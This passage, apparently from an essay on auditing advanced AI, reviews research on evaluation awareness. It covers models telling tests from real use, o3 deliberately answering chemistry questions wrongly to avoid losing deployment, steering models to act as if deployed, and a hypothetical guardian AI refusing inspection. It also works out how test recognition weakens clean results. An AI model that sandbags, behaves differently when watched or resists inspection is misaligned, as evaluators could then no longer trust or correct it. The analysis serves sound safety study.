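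Audits that rely on behavior can be misled if the system recognizes the test, as Volkswagen's software recognized emissions tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time. People did better, at 92 percent.

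A model can behave differently when it notices it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported on "covert actions," in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts important information. In one example, OpenAI's model o3 read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent on a chemistry test, and deliberately got some answers wrong. Across a wide range of tests, o3 took covert actions 13 percent of the time. After the researchers trained it to read and reason about rules against such behavior, the rate fell to 0.4 percent.

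However, part of the improvement may have come from the models recognizing the tests. They sometimes wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and rarer when they added them. An examiner who measures a rate of 0.4 percent in a test therefore can't assume the same rate in use.

This gives a way to estimate the slip rate in the table. Suppose a hostile AI misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it believes nobody is testing it, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 95 percent of tests, it misbehaves in one test in 200, and 100 clean tests reduce a 10 percent probability of hostility to about 6.3 percent. If it recognizes 99.9 percent, it misbehaves in one test in 10,000, and 100 clean tests reduce the probability only to 9.9 percent. A small improvement in recognizing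 tests can therefore make clean results almost useless as evidence.

Access to a model's internals may help researchers see how it behaves when it doesn't believe it is being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add harmless notes to its code when it believed it was being tested. When they suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with tests, the model mostly wrote code as it would in real use, even when the request plainly came from a test. Anthropic tried something similar before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year, and in some of the experiments the model misbehaved more often once the researchers had suppressed its sense that the situation was artificial.

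In early 2026, the outside examiner Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found nothing newly alarming, according to the system card, the report Anthropic published with the model. But the model wrote so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's goals without considerably more work, and it gave no formal assessment. This was sensible, because a clean report would have encouraged more trust than the tests justified.

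The examiners would need better tools than any of these to check a guardian, because in the experiments researchers planted the hidden behaviors and knew what a correct answer looked like. The examiners would also need the guardian's permission, and the numbers that encode its goals would probably also encode its hazardous research.

Even a friendly guardian might refuse. If a hostile guardian would always refuse and a friendly one would refuse 80 percent of the time, a refusal would raise the probability of hostility from 10 percent to only about 12 percent.
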